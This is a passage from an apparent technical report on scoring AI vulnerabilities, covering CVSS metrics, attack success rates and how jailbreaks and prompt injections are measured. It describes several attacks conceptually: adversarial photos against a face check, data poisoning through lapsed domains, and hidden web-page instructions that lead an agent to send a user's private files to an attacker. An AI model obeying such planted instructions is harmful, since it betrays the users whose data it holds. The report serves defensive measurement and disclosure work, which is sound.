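| Knowledge | Attack complexity, if the attacker needs a secret | Forced |
| Point of access | Attack vector and privileges required | Good for queries to a hosted service; forced for training data and retrieved content |
| Number of queries | None | Absent |
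| Money and computing power | None | Absent |
| Skill | None among the base metrics; exploit maturity is loosely related | Absent |
| Another person's action | User interaction | Good when a person opens a file; forced when an agent opens it for them |

The attack vector shows how far away an attacker can be, but not which part of the system they have to reach. An analyst could choose the same value, Network, for a customer typing into a chatbot, a stranger editing a web page and a company tampering with a dataset.

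FIRST deliberately left out skill. It tells analysts to rate an attack that works every time as Low complexity, "independent of the attacker's knowledge or capabilities". This is reasonable for much conventional software, where one expert can write an exploit that anybody can run. FIRST accounts for this in the exploit maturity metric, noting that easy-to-use exploit code enables unskilled attackers. The reasoning is weaker for an attack that requires new work, money or queries for each target.

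### An altered photo that fools a bank

Suppose a bank lets customers reset a password by uploading a photo, which a face recognition model compares with the one on file. An attacker who has the weights can calculate how each pixel affects the match. They change their own photo slightly to improve its match with another customer, recalculate, and repeat until the model accepts it as that customer, then upload it once.

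Most of the CVSS metrics are easy to score here. The attack works over a network, anyone can start a reset, and the victim does nothing. Attack complexity is harder because it depends on whether the weights count as a secret. FIRST defines a secret as something an attacker can't obtain "through any amount of reconnaissance". Weights on a bank's private server seem to qualify. But High complexity requires a different secret for each target, and if a supplier has sold the same model to fifty banks, one stolen copy works against all of them. An analyst could therefore defend either Low or High.

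The choice between Low and High complexity makes little difference to the score. If the only impact is a High loss of confidentiality, the scores are 8.7 and 8.2 respectively. Both are in the High band, even though the weights might be free to download in the first case and the attacker might have to steal them in the second.

An attack demonstrated with the model's weights may also work without them. Researchers often use the weights to test a system against the worst possible attacker. According to NIST, recent black-box methods can typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries, and attackers can also prepare an input on a substitute model and try it on the real one. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in guidance for Microsoft, warned that someone who extracts a copy of a model can develop new attacks on it entirely offline. A record should therefore state separately whether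 the researcher used the weights and whether the attack fails without them, and it should describe the least demanding method known to work.

The number of queries an attacker needs affects which defences work. A bank that locks an account after five failed photos will block an attacker who needs hundreds of tries, but not one who already has a finished photo. How often the finished photo works is a separate measure that belongs with exploitability.

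Real attackers often use much simpler methods than calculating changes to an image. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, some using masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. US prosecutors later described a man who had used wigs for the same purpose. A bank that read "requires the weights" in a vulnerability record might wrongly conclude that its face check was at little risk.

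### A lapsed domain in a training set

Some publishers of training data distribute a list of web addresses, and developers download the content themselves. As NIST explains, an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on the list and replace their content. The attacker needs to know the list, which may be public, but doesn't need to know anything about the model. The point of access is the training data, and the cost is at least the price of the domains.

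The CVSS value for privileges required is None, because buying a domain gives the attacker no access to the developer's system beforehand. The attack vector is harder to assign. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) recommends Network if the vulnerable system itself receives the malicious data, and Local if another system receives it and passes it on. Its example of Local is a browser that saves a harmful document for a word processor to open. A developer might download the images with one program and train on them with another, so the value depends on whether the analyst treats the two programs as one system.

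User interaction is uncertain too, because someone at the developer probably had to start the download. One analyst might call this Passive, like running a program that loads a file an attacker has planted, while another might say that routine training involves no victim. If the only harm is a High loss of integrity, the score is 8.7 for Network with no interaction and 6.8, which is Medium, for Local with passive interaction.

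Neither score includes some of what a developer would most want to know, such as how much of the data the attacker must control (250 documents in the backdoor study described earlier) and whether the attacker can also choose the labels the model learns from. NIST treats control of the labels as a separate capability, because an attacker who can add a picture but not its label has a harder job. Timing also matters, because a developer who downloaded everything before the domain changed hands is safe. An analyst might record the timing as an attack requirement, but FIRST says to assume that the vulnerable system is already in the configuration the attack needs.

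An attacker can reach the same data in other ways. In an example from Marshall and colleagues, a company collects financial data from a trusted website, and an attacker breaks into that site through SQL injection. This takes more skill than buying a domain but gives the attacker the same control over what the model learns. The record should describe the access as "can change pages from which the developer collects data" and list the ways of getting it separately. Similarly, when an attack combines several vulnerabilities, FIRST recommends that the analyst list each one with its own score, alongside a score for the whole chain.

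### Text on a page that an agent reads later

In the third case, an attacker puts hidden instructions on a web page. Days later, an AI agent reads the page while doing a task for its user, follows the instructions and sends the user's private files to the attacker. If the agent fetches pages itself, the attack vector is Network. Careful analysts could still disagree about privileges and user interaction.

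FIRST sets the privileges metric to None if the attacker "does not require any access to settings or files of the vulnerable system". The value is None if the attacker owns the page. It is also None if the page belongs to a newspaper and only its editors can change it, because the newspaper's website isn't part of the agent's system. The metric therefore leaves out a real obstacle, which is getting the newspaper's page changed.

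The right value is less clear for a company wiki. An analyst who treats the wiki as a separate product would choose None. But if the wiki exists only to supply the agent with information, it is part of the agent's system under FIRST's definition, and an employee's editing account counts as Low privileges. The agent's own permissions, such as access to the user's files, don't count here because the attacker doesn't have them before the attack. They affect the impact.

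FIRST's wording supports more than one value for User Interaction when an attack relies on an AI agent. The value is None if the attack works "without interaction from any human user, other than the attacker". But FIRST introduces the metric by asking whether "a separate user (or user-initiated process)" has to take part, and an agent working on a user's request looks very much like a user-initiated process.

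Passive requires "limited interaction by the targeted user with the vulnerable system and the attacker's payload". This case resembles FIRST's example of a website that an attacker has modified, except that here the user never visits the page. The user interacts with the agent, and only the agent interacts with the payload. An analyst who reads the "and" in the definition strictly could therefore choose None.

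The details of the task matter as well:

- If the agent checks the news every morning without anyone asking, None seems best, although somebody once set up the schedule.
- If the user asks for a summary of recent research and the agent finds the page, Passive seems best.
- If the user gives the agent the address of that particular page, an analyst could argue for Active, which covers "specific, conscious interactions".
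- If the agent asks for permission to send the files and the user agrees, Active is the clear choice, because FIRST's examples include accepting a prompt or security warning.

The resulting scores, if the attack exposes confidential data and does no other harm, are:

| Privileges required | No interaction | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 (High) | 7.1 (High) | 6.9 (Medium) |
| Low | 7.1 (High) | 6.9 (Medium) | 6.8 (Medium) |

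The drop from 8.7 to 7.1 is much larger than any other difference in the table. How an analyst reads one sentence about user interaction could therefore determine whether a company treats the vulnerability as urgent. Microsoft and NVD both rated user interaction as None for EchoLeak, although the victim had to use Copilot.

FIRST could settle this by adding an example about agents to its guidance. Until it does, a record could describe what the person does, such as "asks the agent a question that leads it to the page" or "approves the transfer". Readers could then choose the CVSS value themselves, and a company whose agents run unattended would know that its risk was higher.

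### How long "expert" remains true

Unlike the other fields, the skill an attacker needs can change while the vulnerability and the product stay the same. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grades some of its cybersecurity tasks on a scale from "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with limited security knowledge, to "expert". These grades would be sensible values for a vulnerability record if they stayed accurate for long enough.

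An AISI result from December 2026 suggests that they may not. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, which had strong protections and no planted way in. To succeed, a model had to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password from the part of the network used for research.

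GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, at a median of $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. A year earlier, an analyst describing this attack would almost certainly have written "requires expert skill", correctly. The same skill is now available for $168, at least to someone with an unrestricted copy of the model.

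AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, which an attacker would have to get past. OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some requests still get through, but an attacker would have to keep getting help over many hours of work. Open-weight models could remove this obstacle, because people can run them without the developer's monitoring and train away their refusals. AISI found that one such model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on its narrow cyber tasks as the best models released four months earlier. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports that open-weight models may have abilities comparable to Astra's in 2027.

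Skill still separates some cases. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a set of 226 security challenges on real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them, and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and failed to solve the other 140. AISI also tested attacks on a conventional network, so its result is only indirect evidence about attacks on AI models. For those attacks, "expert" was often a poor description anyway. Writing a hidden instruction on a web page takes little training, and a good coding agent could probably carry out the calculations for the altered photo.

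A stronger reason to keep describing the attacker is that skill can't replace access. In the AISI test, the models started on a computer connected to the network, and a mistake in the router's settings let them pose as machines inside it, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer ones. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the researchers as saying that this amounted to starting from "assumed compromise", and that a real attacker would still have to get initial access and avoid or outpace any defenders. Nobody was watching the simulated network. AISI plans to test inside and outside starting points separately in the next version, which should show how much difference access makes.

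An attacker who can't change anything an agent reads can't plant instructions for it, however skilled they are. Skill and access aren't completely independent, since a skilled attacker might gain access by breaking into a website. But the break-in uses another vulnerability, which somebody can record and fix. The agent's record still needs to list the ability to edit the page as a requirement for the attack.

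If a record mentions skill, it should give a date and the evidence. "Expert" is much less informative than "a security researcher took three weeks in March 2026" or "an AI model did it in 15 hours for $168, with safeguards off". Readers can update either of those descriptions as models improve. Engadget reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has advised organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated, and skill ratings of that age should be treated as outdated too.

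### The minimum entry

An analyst often won't know all six values and probably won't finish a long form, so it makes sense to require only a few facts about the attacker. Krawczyk and colleagues found that nearly all records in the AI Incident Database have the basic details, such as the date and the system, but that people inconsistently fill in the optional classifications, including the attacker's intent.

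Every entry should state what the attacker must be able to reach or change, including any account they need, what they must know about the system, and what anyone else must do. For the three cases, that would be:

| Case | Access | Knowledge | Another person's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered photo | Can upload a photo to the reset page; no account needed | Weights used, but not shown to be necessary | None |
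| Poisoned dataset | Controls a web domain on the dataset's list | The list of addresses | The developer downloads the data after the change |
| Web page | Can edit a page that the agent may read | Nothing about the model | The user gives the agent a task that leads to the page |

A customer can act on each of these facts. The bank can find out whether its model's weights are public, the developer can check when it downloaded the data, and the agent's user can restrict which sites it reads. The facts also change more slowly than skill or cost, although a new attack method could make one out of date. For example, somebody might show that 300 queries to the bank's model work as well as having its weights. The entry should therefore give a date and describe the least demanding method known.

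The field for the number of queries should be required only when an attack depends on sending many of them, because the operator can then respond by limiting queries. The fields for money, computing power and skill can stay optional. An analyst who doesn't know a value should write "unknown", since a reader might take a blank to mean that the attacker needs nothing.

None of this requires a new database. CNAs can already put the three facts in a CVE record's description, though software can't easily search them there. FIRST's guide also allows CVSS extensions, which can add metrics in a new group with its own vector string if they leave the existing metrics unchanged. The new metrics need not affect the score, so an AI extension could record that an attacker needs to edit retrieved content without anyone having to decide how much that should change the score. A flaw database could use the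 same fields, with one more value for cases where there was no attacker, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

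## Measuring exploitability when attacks succeed only sometimes

An attacker can have everything an attack requires and still fail. Someone who prepares altered photos to get into ten customers' bank accounts might fool the bank's face check for only three. An instruction hidden in a web page might take over an agent on Monday and fail on Tuesday, although neither the page nor the agent has changed.

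Researchers usually demonstrate a vulnerability with a proof of concept, a working example of the attack. For much conventional software, one success is good evidence that the attack will work again on any unpatched copy. Language models are less predictable because they usually generate each piece of text partly at random, to a degree that depends on the temperature setting. One success still proves that an attack is possible, but the attack might work nearly always or once in a thousand attempts. A supplier also can't confirm a fix by trying the original input once, because an attack that still works sometimes might fail on that attempt.

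Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. When the researchers later reran a selection of the successful attacks, many failed against the model they had originally beaten. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that requests that failed on a single try could succeed over many. They sent 50 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2, a small and fairly old model. An AI judge counted no successes when the model answered each request once, but at least one success for half of the requests when it answered each 100 times.

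### What an attack success rate has to state

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attack's stated goal under stated conditions. Many papers use the same term for the share of goals that an attacker achieves at least once. Suppose an attacker tries ten times to steal each of 20 files, and gets ten of the files once each. The attacker has succeeded in 5% of attempts but achieved 50% of the goals. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, sensibly gives both figures for one test. An automated attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and at least once in 31 of 40 scenarios.

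Readers also need to know the conditions. An entry for ClaimsDesk, the invented insurance agent from earlier, might look like this:

| Condition | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | The agent pays a claim that nobody approved |
| Judge | A program checks the payment log |
| Trials | 14 successes in 200 attempts, each with a different letter |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, extended reasoning on |
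| Model snapshot | ClaimsDesk 4.2, with the hash of its model file |
| Defences | Document filter on, payment approval off |
| Adaptation | The attacker knew about the filter and revised the wording before the 200 attempts began |

A small change to the attack's goal can halve the measured success rate. In the competition, most attacks had to make an agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but hid it in only about half of those, so its published rate was 8.5%. The rate also depends on which trials are counted, because participants could try out an attack before submitting it for judging. Their 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

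The choice of judge can make an even larger difference. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open-weight models. One method succeeded for 96.0% of requests when a program counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. When an AI model judged how specific and convincing the answers were, the method's success rate was 2.7%. Many of the answers were harmless. Of 50 checked from one model, 31 only restated the request in English.

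AI judges also make many mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared the verdicts of several AI judges with human verdicts on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the successful attacks, while three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,442 human-checked answers and found that AI judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

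Using the same judge for two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain. If the judge wrongly flags a share F of the failed attacks and correctly flags a share T of the successful ones, and the true rate is R, the measured rate will on average be:

`T × R + F × (1 − R)`

The judge's true positive rate (T) and false positive rate (F) can differ between systems, for example because one model has an unusual way of refusing. In one paper's example, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

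For many security vulnerabilities, a program can tell whether an attack succeeded by checking, for example, whether a payment or an email went out. Judging whether a jailbreak produced useful instructions for a weapon is harder, because it requires expertise that keyword searches and typical AI judges lack.

Even the model and its settings can be hard to state correctly. Anthropic reports that Gray Swan, the security company that ran some of its tests, mislabelled some earlier runs as "without thinking" when the models were using extended reasoning. In another test, safety filters sent about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a record that named only Fable 5.1 would have been incomplete. The fallback made little difference to the success rate, but testers had to record which model answered to know that.

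Attack success rates also depend on the type of task and the defences. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

### What ten or a hundred trials can establish

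If three of ten altered photos fool the bank, the measured rate is 30%, but the true rate could easily be much higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values. The procedure for calculating it produces a range containing the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The Wilson method, which works fairly well for small samples, gives these ranges:

| Successes | Trials | Measured rate | 95% interval |
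|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 30 | 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 30% | 27% to 33% |

Ten trials are enough to show that the attack is a real problem, but not that a new defence has reduced its success rate from 30% to 20%. The interval also accounts only for chance variation between trials, not for an unreliable judge or photos that were unusually easy to alter.

An attack that never succeeds in testing may still work. If its true success rate were 3%, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. No success in 100 trials is therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because three divided by the number of trials gives the approximate limit. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a success.

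### Repeated attempts

Small rates matter because attackers can often try again. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of another, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is:

`1 − (1 − p)^N`

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and about 95% within 300. A supplier that tests such an attack 100 times has more than a one-in-three chance of never seeing it succeed.

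This arithmetic can make weak attacks look strong. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison between one jailbreak method with a success rate of 89% and another with 31%. The first method had 392 chances per request, and the second had one. They also sent Llama 2 each unaltered request 50 times and got at least one success for 83% of the requests, close to the 88% that another study had reported for its best jailbreak. The two studies used different judges, and some of the "harmful" requests were fairly innocent, such as one for tips on using dating apps. Still, a researcher who allows many attempts should compare a jailbreak with repeatedly sending the unaltered request.

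Real attempts are often not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula gives 38% for ten attempts, close to the measured rate, but 99% for 100, probably because some attacks or scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success against half of all targets and no chance against the other half. The average success rate is 1%, for which the formula gives 95% after 300 attempts, but an attacker who tries each target 300 times will beat only about 50% of them.

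Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for these differences by assuming that the chances of success for different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If a share S of requests succeed within n attempts, their estimate for a larger number N is:

`1 − (1 − S) × (n ÷ N)^α`

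α comes from the test data. It is small when many requests have a chance of success close to zero, and the success rate then rises slowly with more attempts. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 84% should succeed within 1,000. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. Ranking attacks by their single-attempt success rates can therefore give the wrong order for an attacker who makes many attempts.

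Independence can fail for other reasons:

- A system may give the same input the same result every time. Uploading a failed photo to the bank again will probably fail again.
- The attacker may learn from each failure, which improves later attempts.
- The operator may notice the failures and block the attacker, so the number of queries an attack needs can matter as much as its success rate.
- Many victims may share a weakness. If an attacker sends one email to 1,000 assistants and the average chance is 1%, the expected number of successes is ten, but the email might work on a hundred similar assistants or on none.

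The email example also shows why a low success rate can be a poor reason to postpone a fix. The attacker doesn't need to succeed against any particular assistant and loses almost nothing when an attempt fails. The rate would matter much more to a thief who has one chance to fool a face check before a guard arrives.

### Attackers who adapt

A defence may stop every attack on a list and still fail against someone who knows how it works. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of attacker. The non-adaptive attacker doesn't know the defence and uses a fixed page. The adaptive attacker can test the defended agent for up to ten rounds and revise the page each time. The transfer attacker reuses pages developed against another agent without testing them on the target.

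In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had been reported to hold attack success rates near zero. They chose and tuned an attack for each defence, and against most defences the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. For two defences that rely on extra instructions to the model, existing attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and the tuned attacks more than 95%. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could fail, not how much effort it would take. The results are good evidence against claims of near-perfect protection, but they don't show how often an ordinary criminal would succeed.

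The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar difference on a smaller scale. In its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent using a Claude model from October 2024, while the best new attack, designed for that model, succeeded 81% of the time. The testers developed the new attacks on some tasks and measured them on others. This is good practice because picking the best of many attacks and reporting its score from the same trials usually overstates its success rate.

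Newer models resist known attacks much better than older ones. AI4I (2026), a research institute, found that fixed jailbreak templates succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts against each model it tested. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from an attacking model that rewrote its prompts after each refusal, and most of these took one or two revisions.

Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 vary in the same way. On a fixed set of attacks, the success rate was 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% within 15. In the coding test with the automated attacker, it was 9.26% per attempt, or 2.05% with an extra detector switched on. Fable 5.1 did better than Claude Opus 5 on the fixed attacks (1.0% against 4.8% within 15 attempts) but worse against the automated attacker (9.26% against 2.68% per attempt). The tests used different scenarios, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference.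 The attacker was also not fully adaptive, because Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones. A record should describe it as "trained on earlier versions" rather than "adaptive".

Even a fixed set of attacks changes when testers update it. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gave Opus 5 an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts in July. The model's later rate was 4.8%, but by then Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and started testing with its safety filters on. A customer comparing the two numbers might wrongly conclude that Opus 5 had become less safe.

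### Transfer between models

Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from their competition and tried them on every model. Success rates in the competition had ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 44 of these attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5.

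*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same pattern with different tasks. Attacks that succeeded against GPT-5 transferred to other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that succeeded against DeepSeek-R1.

Given these results, a supplier that learns of an attack that beat a robust model in somebody else's product has good reason to test its own product at once, even if it uses a different model. An attack that beat only a weak model is less worrying. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) warns that shared weaknesses could make different AI systems fail together, so a company that uses a second model to check the first may have less protection than it expects.

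Transfer tests use attacks that have already succeeded on at least one model, so Qwen3 VL's transfer rate of 53% doesn't mean that half of all new attacks on it will work. A record should list the number of successes and trials for each tested model and mark untested models "unknown".

### How existing ratings treat reliability

CVSS has almost no way to record how often an attack works. An analyst would give the same base values to a prompt injection that works 1% of the time and one that works 90% of the time, as with race conditions. The exploit maturity metric doesn't help, because a published demonstration that worked once in a thousand attempts counts as much as a reliable one. AIVSS's threat multiplier has the same gap.

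Jailbreak severity scales ask what the attacker gains. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, published when Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available again, has five levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). An assessor scores four things and adds up the results:

- How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- How many kinds of attack it helps with.
- How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
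- How easily an attacker could find the technique.

Reliability affects the score only indirectly. A jailbreak scores lower on the first question if many of its outputs are useless and an expert has to pick out the good ones. Assessors can raise the total but not lower it, and they can raise it for one very dangerous output even if the technique is unreliable. This makes sense for a jailbreak, because an attacker may need a dangerous answer only once. It would work less well for the bank's face check, where each failed attempt could alert the bank.

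A jailbreak's CJS level can also fall without any change to the model. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software. In December 2021, before other tools could find it, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today it would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Anyone who publishes a CJS level should therefore date it.

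0DIN, a bug bounty programme that pays researchers for flaws in generative AI, uses a formula. According to 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly*, the score from 0 to 10 is:

`10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × fidelity)`

The first three values are the shares of tested vendors, models and harmful subjects that the jailbreak affects. Fidelity is the average quality of the successful answers. If a jailbreak affects three of five vendors, seven of ten models and three of five subjects, with a fidelity of 80%, it scores 6.75. The formula usefully rewards jailbreaks that transfer widely, but failed attempts don't reduce fidelity, so two jailbreaks could have the same score even if one works on the first attempt and the other on the fiftieth. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* also sets a 70% threshold for some submissions, but it applies to the content of an answer, not the success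 rate.

A cost estimate includes reliability more directly, because the attacker also pays for failed attempts. FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models, and the results differed by a factor of more than 100. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports finding no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Cost is easy to understand and helps when comparing attackers' budgets, but it can fall quickly as attack tools improve. It is also of little use for assessing attacks in which the victim's agent pays for the computing.

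| Measure | Would it separate a 1% attack from a 90% attack? |
|---|---|
| CVSS attack complexity | No |
| CVSS exploit maturity | No |
| EPSS | Only if attackers used the reliable one more |
| Anthropic's jailbreak scale | Partly, through the attacker's gain and effort |
| 0DIN's score | Not directly |
| FAR.AI's cost estimate | Partly, because failures add to the cost |
| Measured rate with its interval | Yes, with enough trials |

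### Whether EPSS can work for AI

EPSS predicts whether someone will try to exploit a vulnerability, not how likely each attempt is to succeed. An injection that works once in a thousand attempts could deserve a high EPSS score if criminals were sending it to millions of inboxes.

The harder problem is collecting evidence of attacks. EPSS is trained on records of past exploitation, and much of that evidence comes from sensors that look for known patterns in network traffic. These sensors can detect attacks on a network appliance such as NetScaler if the malicious requests have a distinctive form. A hidden instruction in an email is harder to detect because it is written in ordinary language and the attacker can reword it for every victim. The connection is usually encrypted, and the agent's response may look like normal work. Often only the company running the agent has logs that could reveal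 the attack, and it may not know what to look for.

If nobody detects prompt injection attacks, the EPSS model will rate the vulnerabilities behind them as unlikely to be exploited, whether or not this is true. At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum, Robert Hansen argued that data on real exploitation are a better guide to priorities than the number of vulnerabilities. That is good advice where people can observe exploitation, but a low EPSS score for prompt injection may reflect a lack of sensors, so security teams shouldn't treat it as evidence of safety.

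EPSS can still work for conventional vulnerabilities in AI products, such as a command injection in serving software. It might eventually work for prompt injection if providers shared what they detect. Anthropic, for example, already runs detectors in many of its products that flag text resembling an injected instruction. Providers would have to match their detections to CVE records, agree on what counts as exploitation and protect their customers' data. EPSS would still not cover most jailbreaks, because they have no CVE identifier.

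### A number or a category

A measured success rate, unlike a category, lets a supplier test whether a fix reduced the rate and lets a customer estimate the risk from 1,000 emails. Rates could also make disputes easier to settle. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers contest the severity of jailbreaks and decide alone when to update their safeguards. If a researcher reports 40 successes in 100 attempts and the developer gets two in 100, they can compare judges, settings and defences to find out why, whereas they would have less to compare if they reported only "high" and "low".

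The argument for using a category instead of a rate is that most readers will remember the number and forget the conditions. Fable 5.1's rate could be 0.1% or 9.26% depending on those conditions, and a supplier would have an obvious reason to publish the lower one. Measurement also takes time. At the July forum, Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that engineers can spend longer deciding whether a vulnerability is exploitable than they would need to fix it. If ClaimsDesk's supplier can require approval for payments this afternoon, it shouldn't wait for 1,000 trials. Chouldechova and colleagues also accept that some testing only needs to show that a failure is possible.

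Categories based on success rates are hard to assign near their boundaries. Suppose a scheme calls attacks "rare" below 10%, "intermittent" from 10% to 50% and "reliable" above that. Three successes in ten trials give an interval of 11% to 60%, so the attack could be intermittent or reliable. With thirty successes in 100 trials, the whole interval falls within the intermittent band. An analyst should choose a band only if it contains the whole interval, and otherwise write "demonstrated, rate uncertain".

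The best entry would probably contain the raw counts and conditions, plus a category for people who need to sort many records quickly. The counts are easy to publish once someone has run the trials, and readers can calculate the interval from them. A researcher with only one success should be able to report "1 success, number of attempts not recorded". That is less informative than a rate, but less misleading than a percentage based on a guess.

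## What existing records, policies and scorers show

Estimates of how many CVE records concern AI range from a handful a year to more than two thousand. Most of the difference comes from what people count as an AI vulnerability, so the kinds of vulnerability counted matter more than the totals.

### Counting AI vulnerabilities

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. One agent proposed a category for each record and another criticised the proposal. The "AI supply chain" category covers conventional vulnerabilities in the software used to build and run AI systems, and "adversarial AI" covers attacks on the AI itself.

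| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Not AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |

Two-thirds of the AI records therefore describe conventional vulnerabilities, which helps the case for keeping the existing schemes. This result doesn't show that CVE covers AI well, though, because the study started from CVE records and so could not have found a biased hiring model or a vulnerability that a provider fixed on its own servers without assigning an identifier.

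The adversarial count is also sensitive to the classifier's accuracy, because AI records are so rare. If the agents misclassified 0.5% of the non-AI records as adversarial, they would add about 630 records, nearly as many as the category already contains.

Maugeri then matched the adversarial records to NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks and found that some categories in the taxonomy were underrepresented. Those attacks may be uncommon in practice, they may rarely get a CVE identifier, or analysts may describe them too briefly for anyone to recognise. Maugeri asks for more detailed records and suggests that future studies also use suppliers' full advisories and the related CWE and CAPEC entries. If a classifier has to look outside the record to identify the type of attack, a customer probably does too. That supports adding fields for the attack technique and what the attacker needs, whichever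 database holds them.

According to Black Kite's *The AI Factor*, the security company Trend Micro counted over 2,100 AI-related CVE records in 2025, or 4.42% of all those published, compared with about 1,600 in 2024. Trend Micro's figure for 2024 alone is about 80% of Maugeri's total for the whole period, so the two almost certainly used different definitions. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) counted far fewer, with four records in 2024, all for prompt injection, and thirteen in the part of 2025 it covered. It looked only for vulnerabilities in AI frameworks and their implementations, and treated products such as WordPress plugins with AI features as edge cases.

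Expel tracked more than 1,250 CVE records across 50 AI vendors and found evidence that 4.2% had been exploited. That low share is a good reason not to treat every AI vulnerability as an emergency, but it is weaker evidence about prompt injection, which is harder to detect.

The causes in these records are mostly familiar too. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined GitHub's security advisories for packages that work with language models and found 99 different CWE codes. The most common was CWE-94, code injection, with 24 occurrences. Command injection (CWE-77) and unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502) had 22 each. Unsafe deserialisation affects model files in Python's pickle format, and one such advisory concerns vLLM, software for serving models.

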